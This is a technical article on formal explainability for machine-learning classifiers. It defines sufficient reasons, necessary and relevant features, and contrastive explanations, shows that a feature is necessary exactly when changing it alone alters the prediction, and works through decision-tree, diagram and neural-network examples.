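# Relevant and Necessary Features in the Sufficient Reasons for One Prediction

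## Sufficient reasons for one prediction, and the features they share

A classifier is a function that assigns every input to one of a finite number of classes. The input is a list of feature values, such as a loan applicant's income, age and debts, or the pixels of an image. The assigned class is the prediction, such as "approve" or "decline" for the loan, or the digit 3 or 8 for the image. Engineers usually get the function by training a model on data, and the model may be anything from a small decision tree to a neural network. Researchers in explainable AI try to make such models understandable to the people who rely on them, and much of their work is on explaining why a single input got its class.

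The best-known tools for explaining a prediction give each feature a weight. SHAP and LIME, two widely used ones, compute these weights approximately. Marques-Silva (2022) objects in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* that such tools offer no guarantees, and gives the example of an explanation that fits a declined loan application and an approved one equally well.

Formal explainability, the field Marques-Silva surveys, treats the trained model as a mathematical function and looks for sets of features whose values provably guarantee the prediction. Such a set is a sufficient reason if no feature can be removed from it without losing that guarantee. One prediction can have many sufficient reasons, sometimes billions, so researchers summarise them with two sets of features. The necessary features are those in every sufficient reason, and the relevant features are those in at least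 one.

### Sufficient sets and sufficient reasons

Let the features be $\mathcal{F}=\{1,\dots,m\}$, where feature $i$ takes values from a domain $\mathbb{D}_i$, and let the input space $\mathbb{F}$ be the set of all combinations of such values. The classifier is a function $\kappa$ from $\mathbb{F}$ to the set of classes. The instance is the one input $\mathbf{v}=(v_1,\dots,v_m)$ whose prediction $c=\kappa(\mathbf{v})$ needs explaining. In the notation of Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, a set of features $\mathcal{X}\subseteq\mathcal{F}$ is a sufficient set for this prediction if

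$$\forall\,\mathbf{x}\in\mathbb{F}:\quad \Big[\bigwedge_{i\in\mathcal{X}}(x_i=v_i)\Big]\;\rightarrow\;\kappa(\mathbf{x})=c .$$

This means every input that agrees with the instance on the features in $\mathcal{X}$ gets class $c$, whatever values the other features take. The set of all features is always sufficient, because no other input agrees with the instance on all of them, but smaller sufficient sets are more informative.

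A sufficient reason is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient as soon as it loses any one of its features:

$$\mathcal{X}\ \text{is sufficient, and for every } j\in\mathcal{X},\ \ \mathcal{X}\setminus\{j\}\ \text{is not sufficient.}$$

To show that no proper subset of $\mathcal{X}$ is sufficient, it is enough to check the subsets that lack a single feature. Adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, because fixing more features leaves fewer inputs that could get another class. So if any smaller subset were sufficient, some subset lacking just one feature of $\mathcal{X}$ would be too. A set of $k$ features therefore takes $k$ checks instead of nearly $2^k$.

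Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, illustrate these notions with a toy decision tree that separates Cattleya orchids from other orchids, and the same tree will serve throughout. It uses four yes/no features: $x_1$, the plant has fragrant flowers; $x_2$, it has one or two leaves; $x_3$, it has large flowers; $x_4$, it is sympodial (each new shoot grows from the base of an older one). The tree computes

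$$f = x_4 \wedge \big(x_1 \vee (x_2 \wedge x_3)\big),$$

so it answers "Cattleya" when the plant is sympodial and is either fragrant or both large-flowered and one- or two-leaved.

The plant $(1,1,1,1)$ has all four properties. The tree classifies it as a Cattleya, and the path from the root to the leaf tests all four features. Audemard and colleagues call the features on the path the "direct reason", and a person who reads the tree will naturally offer them as the explanation. But fewer features are enough to guarantee the prediction. If $x_1=1$ and $x_4=1$, the formula is true whatever the leaves and the flower size, so $\{1,4\}$ is a sufficient set. It is also a sufficient reason, because neither feature can be removed. Without feature 1, a plant such as $(0,0,0,1)$ gets the other class, and without feature 4, $(1,1,1,0)$ does. The same kind of check shows that $\{2,3,4\}$ is a sufficient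 reason. There are no others, because a sufficient set must contain 4 (the formula is false when $x_4=0$) and either 1 or both 2 and 3. The set $\{1,2,4\}$ is sufficient, but it is not a sufficient reason because feature 2 can be removed.

Trees learned from data show the same redundancy. Marques-Silva examines a tic-tac-toe tree produced by a program designed to find optimal sparse trees. For one board position, the path tests five squares, yet the only sufficient reason has two features, an x in the top right corner and an x in the bottom right corner. Earlier work that Marques-Silva cites shows that the number of superfluous features on a path can grow without limit as the number of features grows. Marques-Silva concludes that even models people call interpretable need explaining.

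### One notion under several names

Two teams independently brought the idea to machine learning in 2018. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) started with classifiers that compute the probability of a class and compare it with a threshold. Such a classifier is a yes/no function of its features, whatever arithmetic it uses. Shih and colleagues rewrote that function as a decision diagram, a graph that makes many questions about the function easy to answer, and used it to look for the smallest part of the instance that makes all the other features irrelevant to the decision. They called the result a prime implicant explanation, or PI explanation. In Boolean logic, an implicant is a conjunction of conditions that guarantees that a formula is true, and it is prime if none of the conditions is superfluous.

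Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, derived the same sets using abduction, which is reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would account for it. In logical abduction, an explanation is a subset of the available hypotheses that is consistent with a background theory and, together with that theory, entails the observation. Ignatiev and colleagues treated the model as the theory, the instance's feature values as the hypotheses, and the prediction as the observation. The consistency condition then holds automatically, because the values come from an input that exists. The minimal explanations are called "abductive explanations" in much of the later literature. This method needs no decision diagram, only a model that can be written as a set of constraints and given to a solver. Ignatiev and colleagues tried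 it on neural networks.

Darwiche and Hirth introduced the name "sufficient reason" in 2020, according to Darwiche's *Logic for Explainable AI*. For yes/no features, all three names refer to the same sets. Ignatiev and colleagues distinguish between explanations that stop being sufficient if any feature is removed and explanations with the fewest features. Audemard and colleagues call the second kind "minimal sufficient reasons", although every sufficient reason is minimal in the first sense. Here they are called smallest sufficient reasons. The plant $(1,1,1,1)$ has one smallest sufficient reason, $\{1,4\}$.

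Ignatiev and colleagues find one sufficient reason by starting with all the features of the instance and going through them one by one, dropping a feature whenever the solver confirms that the rest still guarantee the prediction. This takes one solver call per feature. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is harder. It may take exponentially many calls in the worst case, and it is NP-hard even for a decision tree, where each call is easy to answer.

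The deletion procedure's answer can depend on the order in which it checks the features. In the orchid example, suppose it checks the features of $(1,1,1,1)$ in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. It drops feature 1, since $\{2,3,4\}$ is sufficient, and must then keep the rest. In the order 4, 3, 2, 1, it must keep feature 4, drops 3 and 2, and keeps 1, so the answer is $\{1,4\}$. Both answers are correct, but they share only feature 4.

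### Necessary, relevant and irrelevant features

A user who sees only one sufficient reason can easily draw the wrong conclusion from it. Shih and colleagues describe a classifier for university admissions with four yes/no features: work experience, first application, entrance exam passed, and good grades. It admits an applicant who has all four. The smallest sufficient reason is work experience and good grades, and a user shown only this reason would naturally, but wrongly, infer that the applicant was admitted because of these two features alone. Their table of the classifier's decisions contains two more sufficient reasons. First application, exam and grades are enough without work experience, and work experience, first application and exam are enough without good grades. No feature is common to all three reasons.

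Two sufficient reasons for one prediction may even have no features in common. In an example from Ignatiev and colleagues, a model takes two integers and outputs 1 if at least one is positive, and 2 otherwise. For the input (3, 2) the output is 1, and either number alone guarantees it, so each is a sufficient reason by itself.

With more features, the sufficient reasons soon become too numerous to list. Audemard and colleagues prove that an instance can have exponentially many of them even when the tree is shallow, with a depth that grows only logarithmically in the number of features. There can also be exponentially many sufficient reasons of the smallest size. The paper's example is a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset for which a decision tree's prediction has 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons. The two it shows differ in many pixels. A reader could not take in all 482 billion, and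 seeing one picked at random reveals little about the rest.

The remedy that Audemard and colleagues propose is to summarise the whole collection by what its members share and what they cover. Write $\mathbb{A}$ for the set of all sufficient reasons for the prediction. In the form that Huang and colleagues give the definition, a feature $t$ is

- necessary if $t\in\bigcap_{\mathcal{X}\in\mathbb{A}}\mathcal{X}$, that is, if it belongs to every sufficient reason;
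- relevant if $t\in\bigcup_{\mathcal{X}\in\mathbb{A}}\mathcal{X}$, that is, if it belongs to at least one;
- irrelevant if $t$ lies outside that union, that is, if it belongs to no sufficient reason.

Every necessary feature is relevant, because every prediction has at least one sufficient reason. The deletion procedure always ends with one. Audemard and colleagues state the definition in terms of values, such as "$x_1=1$", while Huang and colleagues state it in terms of features. The definitions differ only in wording, because a sufficient reason uses only the values of the instance.

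Both groups acknowledge that the two notions are not new and point to logic-based abduction, where researchers ask whether a hypothesis occurs in some explanation of an observation and whether it occurs in all of them. Audemard and colleagues credit Eiter and Gottlob, who studied the computational complexity of such questions in 1995. For example, a doctor may have several possible sets of diseases that would each account for a patient's symptoms. The doctor can safely conclude that the patient has a disease if it appears in every set, but not if it appears in only one.

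The summary can be drastic. A second digit image in the work of Audemard and colleagues has 19,115,685 sufficient reasons, and between them they come down to 6 necessary and 94 relevant pixels. Every one of the 19 million contains the 6 and stays inside the 94, because in general

$$\bigcap_{\mathcal{X}\in\mathbb{A}}\mathcal{X}\;\subseteq\;\mathcal{R}\;\subseteq\;\bigcup_{\mathcal{X}\in\mathbb{A}}\mathcal{X}\qquad\text{for every sufficient reason }\mathcal{R}.$$

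Any two reasons can therefore differ only in features that are relevant but not necessary. Audemard and colleagues use this to determine when a single reason can represent the others. If that reason contains few features beyond the necessary ones, and few relevant features are missing from it, then no other reason can differ much from it.

The relevant features together always form a sufficient set, since they include a whole sufficient reason. The necessary features together usually do not. For the plant $(1,1,1,1)$, the only necessary feature is 4, but being sympodial is not enough to make a plant a Cattleya, since the tree accepts only five of the eight possible plants with $x_4=1$. The necessary features are sufficient only when the prediction has a single sufficient reason. If they are sufficient, they contain some sufficient reason $\mathcal{R}$. Since every sufficient reason contains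 all the necessary features, every sufficient reason also contains $\mathcal{R}$, and by minimality must equal it. The necessary features therefore need not form a core explanation to which the other features merely add detail. At $(1,1,1,1)$, feature 4 guarantees the prediction only in combination with other features, and more than one combination works.

### Contrastive explanations

A sufficient reason answers the question why the prediction is what it is. A user who expected something else may prefer to know what would have to be different. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that one can change together so that the prediction changes, while all the other features keep their values. Marques-Silva writes the condition, before minimality, as

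$$\exists\,\mathbf{x}\in\mathbb{F}:\quad \Big[\bigwedge_{i\notin\mathcal{Y}}(x_i=v_i)\Big]\;\wedge\;\kappa(\mathbf{x})\neq c .$$

By the formula for a sufficient set, this condition holds exactly when the features outside $\mathcal{Y}$ are not sufficient for the prediction. A contrastive explanation is therefore a minimal set of features that must be left unfixed for the prediction to no longer be guaranteed. As with sufficient reasons, minimal means that no feature is superfluous, so a contrastive explanation with three features can coexist with one that has a single feature.

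The plant $(1,1,1,1)$ has three contrastive explanations: $\{4\}$, $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$. Changing $x_4$ alone makes the tree reject the plant. Changing $x_1$ alone does not, because the leaves and the large flowers still satisfy the formula, but changing $x_1$ together with either $x_2$ or $x_3$ does. Each contrastive explanation shares a feature with each of the two sufficient reasons. This is an instance of a duality between contrastive explanations and sufficient reasons, which the test for relevance uses.

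### The orchid at three inputs

Whether a feature is necessary or relevant depends on the instance, so the same decision tree can have very different sets of necessary and relevant features for different plants. The sets below follow directly from the formula for $f$.

| Plant | Prediction | Sufficient reasons | Necessary | Relevant | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1,1) | Cattleya | {1,4}, {2,3,4} | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | {4}, {1,2}, {1,3} |
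| (0,1,1,1) | Cattleya | {2,3,4} | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | {2}, {3}, {4} |
| (0,0,0,0) | other orchid | {4}, {1,2}, {1,3} | none | 1, 2, 3, 4 | {1,4}, {2,3,4} |

The plant $(0,1,1,1)$ lacks fragrant flowers, so the tree can accept it only because of its other three features, and $\{2,3,4\}$ is its only sufficient reason. The necessary and relevant features therefore coincide, as they always do when there is one reason and never do when there are several. Feature 1 is irrelevant here, meaning that the lack of fragrance contributes nothing to this plant's acceptance, even though the path to the leaf tests it. Feature 1 does influence the classifier in general, because a fragrant, sympodial plant is a Cattleya whatever its leaves and flower size. Audemard and colleagues warn against confusing this kind of relevance with notions that apply to a whole class, since a feature can be relevant for one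 member and irrelevant for another.

At $(0,0,0,0)$ the tree rejects the plant, and this prediction has more than one sufficient reason. One is that the plant is not sympodial (feature 4). The others combine the absence of fragrance with either the wrong number of leaves or small flowers. All four features are relevant and none is necessary. Feature 4 is enough by itself to determine the prediction, but it is not necessary because the other sufficient reasons do not include it. At $(1,1,1,1)$, feature 4 is necessary but not sufficient by itself.

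The path does not help distinguish these cases. At $(0,0,0,0)$ it tests only features 1 and 2, and $\{1,2\}$ happens to be a sufficient reason with no redundant features. But the path does not reveal $\{4\}$, the shortest of the three sufficient reasons.

In the first and last rows of the table, the sufficient reasons for each plant are also the contrastive explanations for the other. This happens because turning a feature from 0 to 1 in the orchid function can never take a plant out of the Cattleya class. Any set of features that is enough to keep the all-ones plant in the class is therefore enough to bring the all-zeros plant into it. Other classifiers may not show this pattern.

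A positive prediction can also have no necessary features. Huang and colleagues give a classifier with four features that outputs 1 if at least two of the first three are 1. For the input $(1,1,1,1)$, the sufficient reasons are $\{1,2\}$, $\{1,3\}$ and $\{2,3\}$. Again no feature is necessary. Features 1 to 3 are relevant, and feature 4 is irrelevant, this time because the classifier never uses it.

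The two summary sets also omit information. Neither the majority vote nor the rejected orchid has a necessary feature, but the sets don't show that the orchid has a one-feature reason while the majority vote doesn't. Finding out which features are sufficient together requires reading the reasons themselves.

### Other uses of "necessary" and "irrelevant"

Neighbouring papers use these common words differently, and the term most likely to cause confusion is "necessary reason". Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, introduced this name for a condition that they then prove to be a contrastive explanation. They start from the "complete reason", a single logical formula that captures why the classifier made the decision, and whose prime implicants are the sufficient reasons. The necessary reasons are its prime implicates, the strongest statements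 of the form "this feature has its present value, or that one does" that follow from the formula. For the plant $(1,1,1,1)$ they are "$x_4=1$", "$x_1=1$ or $x_2=1$" and "$x_1=1$ or $x_3=1$". Each whole statement must stay true for the plant to remain a Cattleya for a reason it now has, but either part of an "or" statement can fail if the other holds. Feature 1 therefore occurs in two necessary reasons without being a necessary feature.

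Violating a necessary reason always removes the original justification for a decision, and at least one way of violating it changes the decision. When features have more than two values, other ways may leave the decision unchanged. Darwiche and Ji describe a classifier that rejects an applicant with an SAT score below 1450, a medium grade average, a failed essay and a failed interview. One sufficient reason for the rejection consists of the interview and the essay, and the other consists of the interview, the SAT score and the grade average. The interview is the only necessary feature because it belongs to both. The grade average and the essay form one necessary reason. If the applicant had a high average and had passed the essay, the classifier would admit them. If they had a low average and had passed the essay, it would still reject them, but the original justification would no longer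 hold. The SAT score and the failed interview would be unchanged, but they are not sufficient for a rejection on their own.

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, use "necessary" in yet another way, as a matter of degree. They begin with the textbook meaning in logic, where $x$ is necessary for $y$ if $y$ implies $x$, and relax it to a probability. For a yes/no property $c$ of inputs $z$, and a probability distribution over inputs that the user chooses, the probability that $c$ is necessary for outcome $y$ is

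$$PN(c,y)=P\big(c(z)=1 \mid f(z)=y\big),$$

the share of inputs with that outcome which have the property. Its companion, the probability of sufficiency, reverses the condition: $PS(c,y)=P(f(z)=y\mid c(z)=1)$. Watson and colleagues liken the two to the recall and precision of a rule that predicts the outcome from the property.

The orchid example shows how much this differs from a necessary feature. Suppose all sixteen possible plants are equally likely. Five are Cattleyas, and three of those have $x_2=1$, so the probability that one or two leaves are necessary for being a Cattleya is 3/5. Yet feature 2 is necessary, without qualification, for the prediction at $(0,1,1,1)$. These results are consistent because the probability concerns all Cattleyas, including fragrant ones that don't need the right leaves, whereas the necessary feature concerns the reasons for the prediction on one plant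 that is not fragrant. The implication does hold in the other direction for yes/no features. If every input in the class has the same value for a feature, as every Cattleya has $x_4=1$, then that feature is necessary for every instance in the class, because no set that leaves it free can guarantee the prediction.

Watson and colleagues also set out Pearl's causal version. The probability that $x$ is a necessary cause of $y$ is the probability that $y$ would not have occurred if an intervention had removed $x$, given that both occurred. Calculating it requires a theory of how the variables affect each other, for example how a change in someone's income would alter their debts. The definition of a necessary feature uses no such theory. It treats the classifier as a function and lets the features vary freely. Watson and colleagues report that Galhotra and colleagues consider non-causal uses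 of "necessity" to be "incorrect and misleading". Watson and colleagues disagree, since many ordinary uses of the word are not causal.

The meaning of "irrelevant" also varies, sometimes within the literature on sufficient reasons. Darwiche discusses a patient, Lara, who has diabetes, is overweight and has blood type A, and whom a classifier diagnoses with a disease. The diagnosis has two sufficient reasons, diabetes with weight and diabetes with blood type. Darwiche calls blood type irrelevant given Lara's diabetes and weight, and weight irrelevant given her diabetes and blood type. In this sense, any feature outside a chosen reason is irrelevant relative to that reason. Under Huang and colleagues' definition, weight and blood type are both relevant because each occurs in one of the two reasons, and diabetes is necessary because it occurs in both.

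## How to test whether a feature is necessary

A necessary feature is one that belongs to every sufficient reason for a prediction. To test whether a feature is necessary, it is enough to change that feature alone and see whether the prediction changes. This doesn't require listing the sufficient reasons, which can number in the billions, or finding even one.

### The theorem and its proof

Write $\mathbf{v}_{t\leftarrow b}$ for the input that has value $b$ for feature $t$ and agrees with the instance $\mathbf{v}$ on every other feature. The theorem, which Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025), in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, prove for any model, is

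$$t \text{ is necessary for } \kappa(\mathbf{v})=c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \kappa(\mathbf{v}_{t\leftarrow b})\neq c \ \text{ for some } b\in\mathbb{D}_t .$$

The proof has two steps. The first, which Huang and colleagues had already published, shows that some sufficient reason omits $t$ if and only if $\mathcal{F}\setminus\{t\}$, the set of all features except $t$, is sufficient.

A feature $t$ is necessary if every sufficient reason contains it. This is true exactly when $\mathcal{F}\setminus\{t\}$ is not sufficient. If a sufficient reason omits $t$, it is a subset of $\mathcal{F}\setminus\{t\}$. Adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, so $\mathcal{F}\setminus\{t\}$ is sufficient. Conversely, if $\mathcal{F}\setminus\{t\}$ is sufficient, dropping features from it one at a time, for as long as the rest still guarantee the prediction, leaves a sufficient reason without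 $t$.

The second step determines when $\mathcal{F}\setminus\{t\}$ is sufficient. Only $t$ lies outside this set, so the inputs that agree with the instance on it are $\mathbf{v}_{t\leftarrow b}$, one for each value $b$ of feature $t$. If all of them get class $c$, the set is sufficient. Otherwise, it is not sufficient, and $t$ is necessary. The argument holds for any model and any number of feature values, but it assumes that every value of $t$ is possible alongside the instance's other values.

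*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) had stated the same result a year earlier in terms of contrastive explanations: a feature is necessary if and only if it forms a contrastive explanation by itself. For example, the plant $(0,1,1,1)$ has the contrastive explanations $\{2\}$, $\{3\}$ and $\{4\}$, so its necessary features are 2, 3 and 4.

The deletion procedure finds one sufficient reason by trying to drop each feature in turn. When it checks the first feature, all the others are still in the set, so by the theorem it keeps that feature exactly when the feature is necessary. Once it has dropped a feature, it may keep a later one that is not necessary. For the plant $(1,1,1,1)$, it drops feature 1 and then keeps feature 2, which is not necessary.

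### The test on the orchid tree

The orchid tree computes $f = x_4 \wedge (x_1 \vee (x_2 \wedge x_3))$. Each feature has only two values, so the test flips each one once. The table gives the tree's output, with 1 for "Cattleya" and 0 for "other orchid".

| Feature flipped | Plant (1,1,1,1) | Plant (0,1,1,1) | Plant (0,0,0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
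| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At $(1,1,1,1)$, only flipping $x_4$ changes the output, so feature 4 is the only necessary feature. At $(0,0,0,0)$, no single flip changes the output, so this prediction has no necessary feature. Making the plant sympodial doesn't change the output because the plant would still have neither fragrance nor the right leaves and flowers. Adding any other single property doesn't change it either, because the plant would still not be sympodial.

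For a decision tree, one more quick check after these flips shows whether the prediction has only one sufficient reason. It does exactly when the necessary features together guarantee the prediction. At $(0,1,1,1)$, features 2, 3 and 4 are necessary and together guarantee the prediction, so $\{2,3,4\}$ is the only sufficient reason. At $(1,1,1,1)$, only feature 4 is necessary, and it does not guarantee the prediction by itself, so there are at least two sufficient reasons.

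### Features with finitely many values

If a feature has finitely many values, the test takes one model evaluation per value. The cost of finding all the necessary features of a prediction is then

$$1+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(|\mathbb{D}_i|-1\big)$$

evaluations: one for the instance itself and one for each alternative value of each feature. An image of 28 by 28 black-or-white pixels takes 785 evaluations. With 256 shades of grey per pixel it takes 199,921, which is still feasible for a small network. The test uses only the model's outputs, so someone who can query a model but not inspect it can run it too.

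Capdevielle and Cifuentes conclude that necessity is easy to decide for any model that is itself easy to evaluate, including a neural network, provided the features have few values. By contrast, most questions about sufficient sets are hard for neural networks. According to Bassan and colleagues, checking whether a given set is sufficient for a network's prediction is coNP-complete, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. The check is hard because the features outside the set are free to vary, and $k$ free yes/no features give $2^k$ inputs that might get another class. The necessity test leaves only one feature free, so there are only two inputs to check.

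Huang and colleagues gave a more cautious bound. They showed that one sufficiency check, on the set $\mathcal{F}\setminus\{t\}$, decides whether $t$ is necessary, but they treated that check as being as hard as checking an arbitrary set. It follows that if sufficiency belongs to a complexity class, necessity belongs to the complementary class, in which the "yes" and "no" answers are swapped. Necessity can therefore be tested in polynomial time for models whose sufficiency checks are always easy, such as decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and monotonic classifiers. For neural networks, the bound shows only that necessity is in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers are easy to verify but may be hard to find. The bound is correct, but it doesn't use the special form of the set $\mathcal{F}\setminus\{t\}$.

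The sharper result came in stages. In 2024, Bassan and colleagues listed the necessity test as polynomial-time for neural networks with yes/no inputs. That July, in the lecture *Logic-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Marques-Silva (2024), who also co-wrote the paper with the cautious bound, taught the direct test, which checks whether some other value of the feature would change the output. Capdevielle and Cifuentes then stated the general result for features with any finite number of values.

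Testing whether a feature is necessary takes little computation for a single input. Bassan and colleagues also consider whether a feature is necessary at every possible input, and prove that deciding this is coNP-complete for neural networks. Each test is still quick, but the number of inputs grows exponentially with the number of features.

### Real-valued features in trees and diagrams

A feature such as income or age may have infinitely many values, and then nobody can try them all. For a decision tree nobody needs to, because the tree uses a real-valued feature only by comparing it with thresholds. Suppose the tree's nodes compare feature $x$ with $t_1<t_2<\dots<t_k$. These thresholds cut the range of $x$, from its lowest value $m_x$ to its highest $M_x$, into $k+1$ intervals:

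$$[m_x,t_1],\ (t_1,t_2],\ \dots,\ (t_k,M_x].$$

Two values in the same interval give the same result in every comparison, so they lead to the same leaf. The test therefore needs only one value from each interval. There are at most as many thresholds as nodes, so the test still runs in polynomial time.

Capdevielle and Cifuentes illustrate this kind of tree with a film recommender that uses duration, rating, year and whether the film is historical. It recommends a 90-minute, non-historical film from 2005 with a rating of 0.85. The sufficient reasons are duration with rating, and duration with year. Duration is necessary, so the tree would have rejected the film at some other length. No change to the rating alone or the year alone would have led to a rejection.

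Evaluating the tree again for every interval repeats a lot of work, because most changes affect only the lower part of the path. Capdevielle and Cifuentes therefore give an algorithm that finds all the necessary features in time proportional to the number of features plus the number of nodes. They say that for yes/no trees, the earlier method by Audemard and colleagues takes time proportional to the number of features times the square of the tree's size.

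The new algorithm follows the instance's path from the root to its leaf. A feature that is not tested on this path cannot be necessary, because changing it does not change the path. At each node that tests a feature $x$, the algorithm also explores the other branch, letting $x$ take any value that leads there and keeping the other features at the instance's values. Within that branch, it follows the single direction set by the instance's values, except at nodes that test $x$ again, where it follows every direction that the remaining values of $x$ allow. If it reaches a leaf with a different class, $x$ is necessary.

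For each feature, the algorithm records the interval of values still possible given the path so far. Each exploration from a node on the path stays inside the subtree that branches off there. These subtrees do not overlap, so the algorithm visits each node at most a fixed number of times.

A free binary decision diagram allows an even simpler method. It resembles a decision tree with yes/no features, but branches may merge, and no path tests the same feature twice. The algorithm first works up from the leaves, computing the output that the instance would get if it started at each node. It then follows the instance's path from the root. At the node that tests $x$, it compares the outputs stored at the two children, and $x$ is necessary if they differ. This also takes linear time.

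One such diagram for the orchid function tests $x_4$ first and outputs 0 if it is 0. Otherwise it tests $x_1$ and outputs 1 if it is 1. If $x_1$ is 0, it tests $x_2$ and $x_3$. For the plant $(1,1,1,1)$, the two children of the $x_4$ node have outputs 0 and 1, so feature 4 is necessary. The two children of the $x_1$ node both have output 1, so feature 1 is not. The plant's path ends there without testing features 2 and 3, so they are not necessary either.

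The comparison works because the diagram never tests $x$ again further down. If it did, the stored output would depend on the old value of $x$. In a diagram that repeats features, one can still flip each feature and evaluate the whole diagram again, which is slower but still polynomial. (Anyone who implements the two linear-time methods from the paper should know that it prints both criteria the wrong way round, with a feature counting as necessary when the class never changes. The paper's own theorem gives the version described here.)

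The test is also easy for some models without thresholds on individual features. A linear classifier compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, and increasing one feature moves the sum in only one direction. Bassan and colleagues point out that checking the smallest and largest sums the feature can produce is therefore enough. The same approach works for monotonic classifiers, where raising a feature can never lower the class. If neither the lowest nor the highest value of the feature changes the prediction, no value in between can.

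### Real-valued inputs to neural networks

Neural networks do not usually behave this steadily. As one input increases, the prediction may change and change back many times. Finding one value that changes the prediction proves that a feature is necessary, but testing only a sample of values cannot prove that it is unnecessary.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, show that sampling can miss a change in a network's output. They studied a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, and varied only the distance of the other aircraft in a head-on encounter. Their exact method found a region where the network advised a strong left turn, within a range of distances where it otherwise advised a weak left turn. The sampling they compared it with missed this region.

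The exact method applies to networks made of piecewise-linear parts, such as ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Varying one feature over a bounded range, with the others fixed, traces a line segment through the input space. The algorithm goes through the network layer by layer and cuts this segment wherever a unit switches between its two behaviours, until the network is linear on every piece. The test for necessity then needs only the scores at the ends of the pieces. If the instance's class has the highest score at both ends of a piece, it also has the highest score everywhere between them, because the differences between scores are linear there.

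The running time depends on the number of pieces. With $\ell$ ReLU layers of $d$ units each, Sotoudeh and Thakur prove an upper bound of order $d^{\ell}$, which is polynomial in $d$ for fixed $\ell$ but exponential in $\ell$. In practice most units did not switch, and the algorithm often took only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units.

Bassan and colleagues state that deciding whether a feature is necessary becomes NP-complete for neural networks when the inputs are continuous. It was less clear how much of this difficulty remains when only one input varies. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) proved that deciding whether any input makes a ReLU network produce a specified kind of output is NP-complete. They left open whether fixing the network's dimensionality would make this easier.

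*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem remains NP-complete even for a network with a single real input between 0 and 1 and four neurons per layer. The proof takes a logical formula with $n$ true/false variables and encodes each possible assignment as a number with $n$ base-4 digits, with 1 for true and 3 for false. A small block of the network, repeated $n$ times, detects whether the input is close to one of these $2^n$ codes. Later layers extract the digits and evaluate the formula, so finding a suitable input amounts to finding an assignment that makes the formula true.

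With the other features fixed, a two-class network is a function of one number, so testing whether a real-valued feature is necessary means checking whether any value of it changes the predicted class. The networks that make this hard are narrow but very deep. This fits Sotoudeh and Thakur's bound on the computation required, which grows exponentially only with depth. With one neuron per layer, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Bournez and colleagues leave widths two and three open for arbitrary real inputs.

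### When several combinations secure the outcome

By the theorem, a feature is necessary exactly when it has a one-feature counterfactual, such as "if this plant were not sympodial, the tree would not classify it as a Cattleya". If no single change would alter the prediction, it has no necessary features, even if it depends heavily on some of them.

Two voting rules in the lecture by Marques-Silva show that the test can miss a feature when a lower threshold gives it more power over the outcome. Five yes/no features have weights 10, 5, 5, 2 and 1, and all five are 1 in the instance. The model outputs 1 if the total weight of the features equal to 1 reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 15, the sufficient reasons are $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$. Setting $x_1$ to 0 leaves a total weight of 13, which is too low, so feature 1 is necessary. With a threshold of 10, the sufficient reasons are $\{1\}$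 and $\{2,3\}$. Feature 1 is now enough by itself, but it is no longer necessary, because the remaining weight of 13 still reaches the threshold.

A prediction can have no necessary feature even when its sufficient reasons overlap. In the two-out-of-three majority vote, any two sufficient reasons share a feature, but no feature is necessary, because if any one changes, the other two still form a majority.

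A related notion from the same lecture, membership in every contrastive explanation, covers some of these cases. A feature has this property exactly when it forms a sufficient reason by itself. With the threshold of 10, the contrastive explanations are $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$, so any change that reverses the outcome must include feature 1. Likewise, the rejected orchid $(0,0,0,0)$ can be classified as a Cattleya only if $x_4$ changes. But this test must let all the other features vary, so it takes more computation than the single-change test, and it identifies no features in the majority vote, where none is sufficient alone.

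Bassan and colleagues, and later Capdevielle and Cifuentes, prove that a feature which is relevant for at least one input is also necessary for at least one input, so a relevant feature that fails the test at one input passes it at another. Removing $t$ from a sufficient reason that contains it leaves a set that is no longer sufficient, so some input agrees with the instance on that set but gets another class. Giving that input the instance's value of $t$ restores the whole sufficient reason, and with it the original class. Changing $t$ alone therefore changes the prediction at that input, so $t$ is necessary there.

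Capdevielle and Cifuentes use this test to score features for a whole model, by counting the inputs at which each feature is necessary. For the orchid tree, feature 4 is necessary for 10 of the 16 possible plants, feature 1 for 6, and features 2 and 3 for 2 each. Three plants have no necessary feature. They also scored decision trees trained on public data about house prices, bicycle rentals and incomes. The features with the highest scores were mostly the ones described as most important in published analyses and user reports. This is fairly weak evidence, since the reference rankings came from their own reading of other people's work. The score also describes the model rather than any single prediction, so it does not help a user whose own case has no necessary features.

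Capdevielle and Cifuentes call the theorem "bittersweet" because it makes necessity easy to test but also shows that the condition is very strong. They suggest that it may be too strong to be the best choice for explanation. It is clearly too strong to explain a prediction completely, since models that combine overlapping evidence often make predictions that no change to a single feature can reverse. Testing for necessity is still an excellent first step. When each feature has few values, the test is exact even for a neural network. A positive result comes with a specific value that anyone can enter into the model to confirm it. A negative result shows only that changing that feature alone cannot change the prediction. The feature may still be part of a combination that guarantees the prediction, which has to be checked with a test for relevance.

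## How to test whether a feature is relevant

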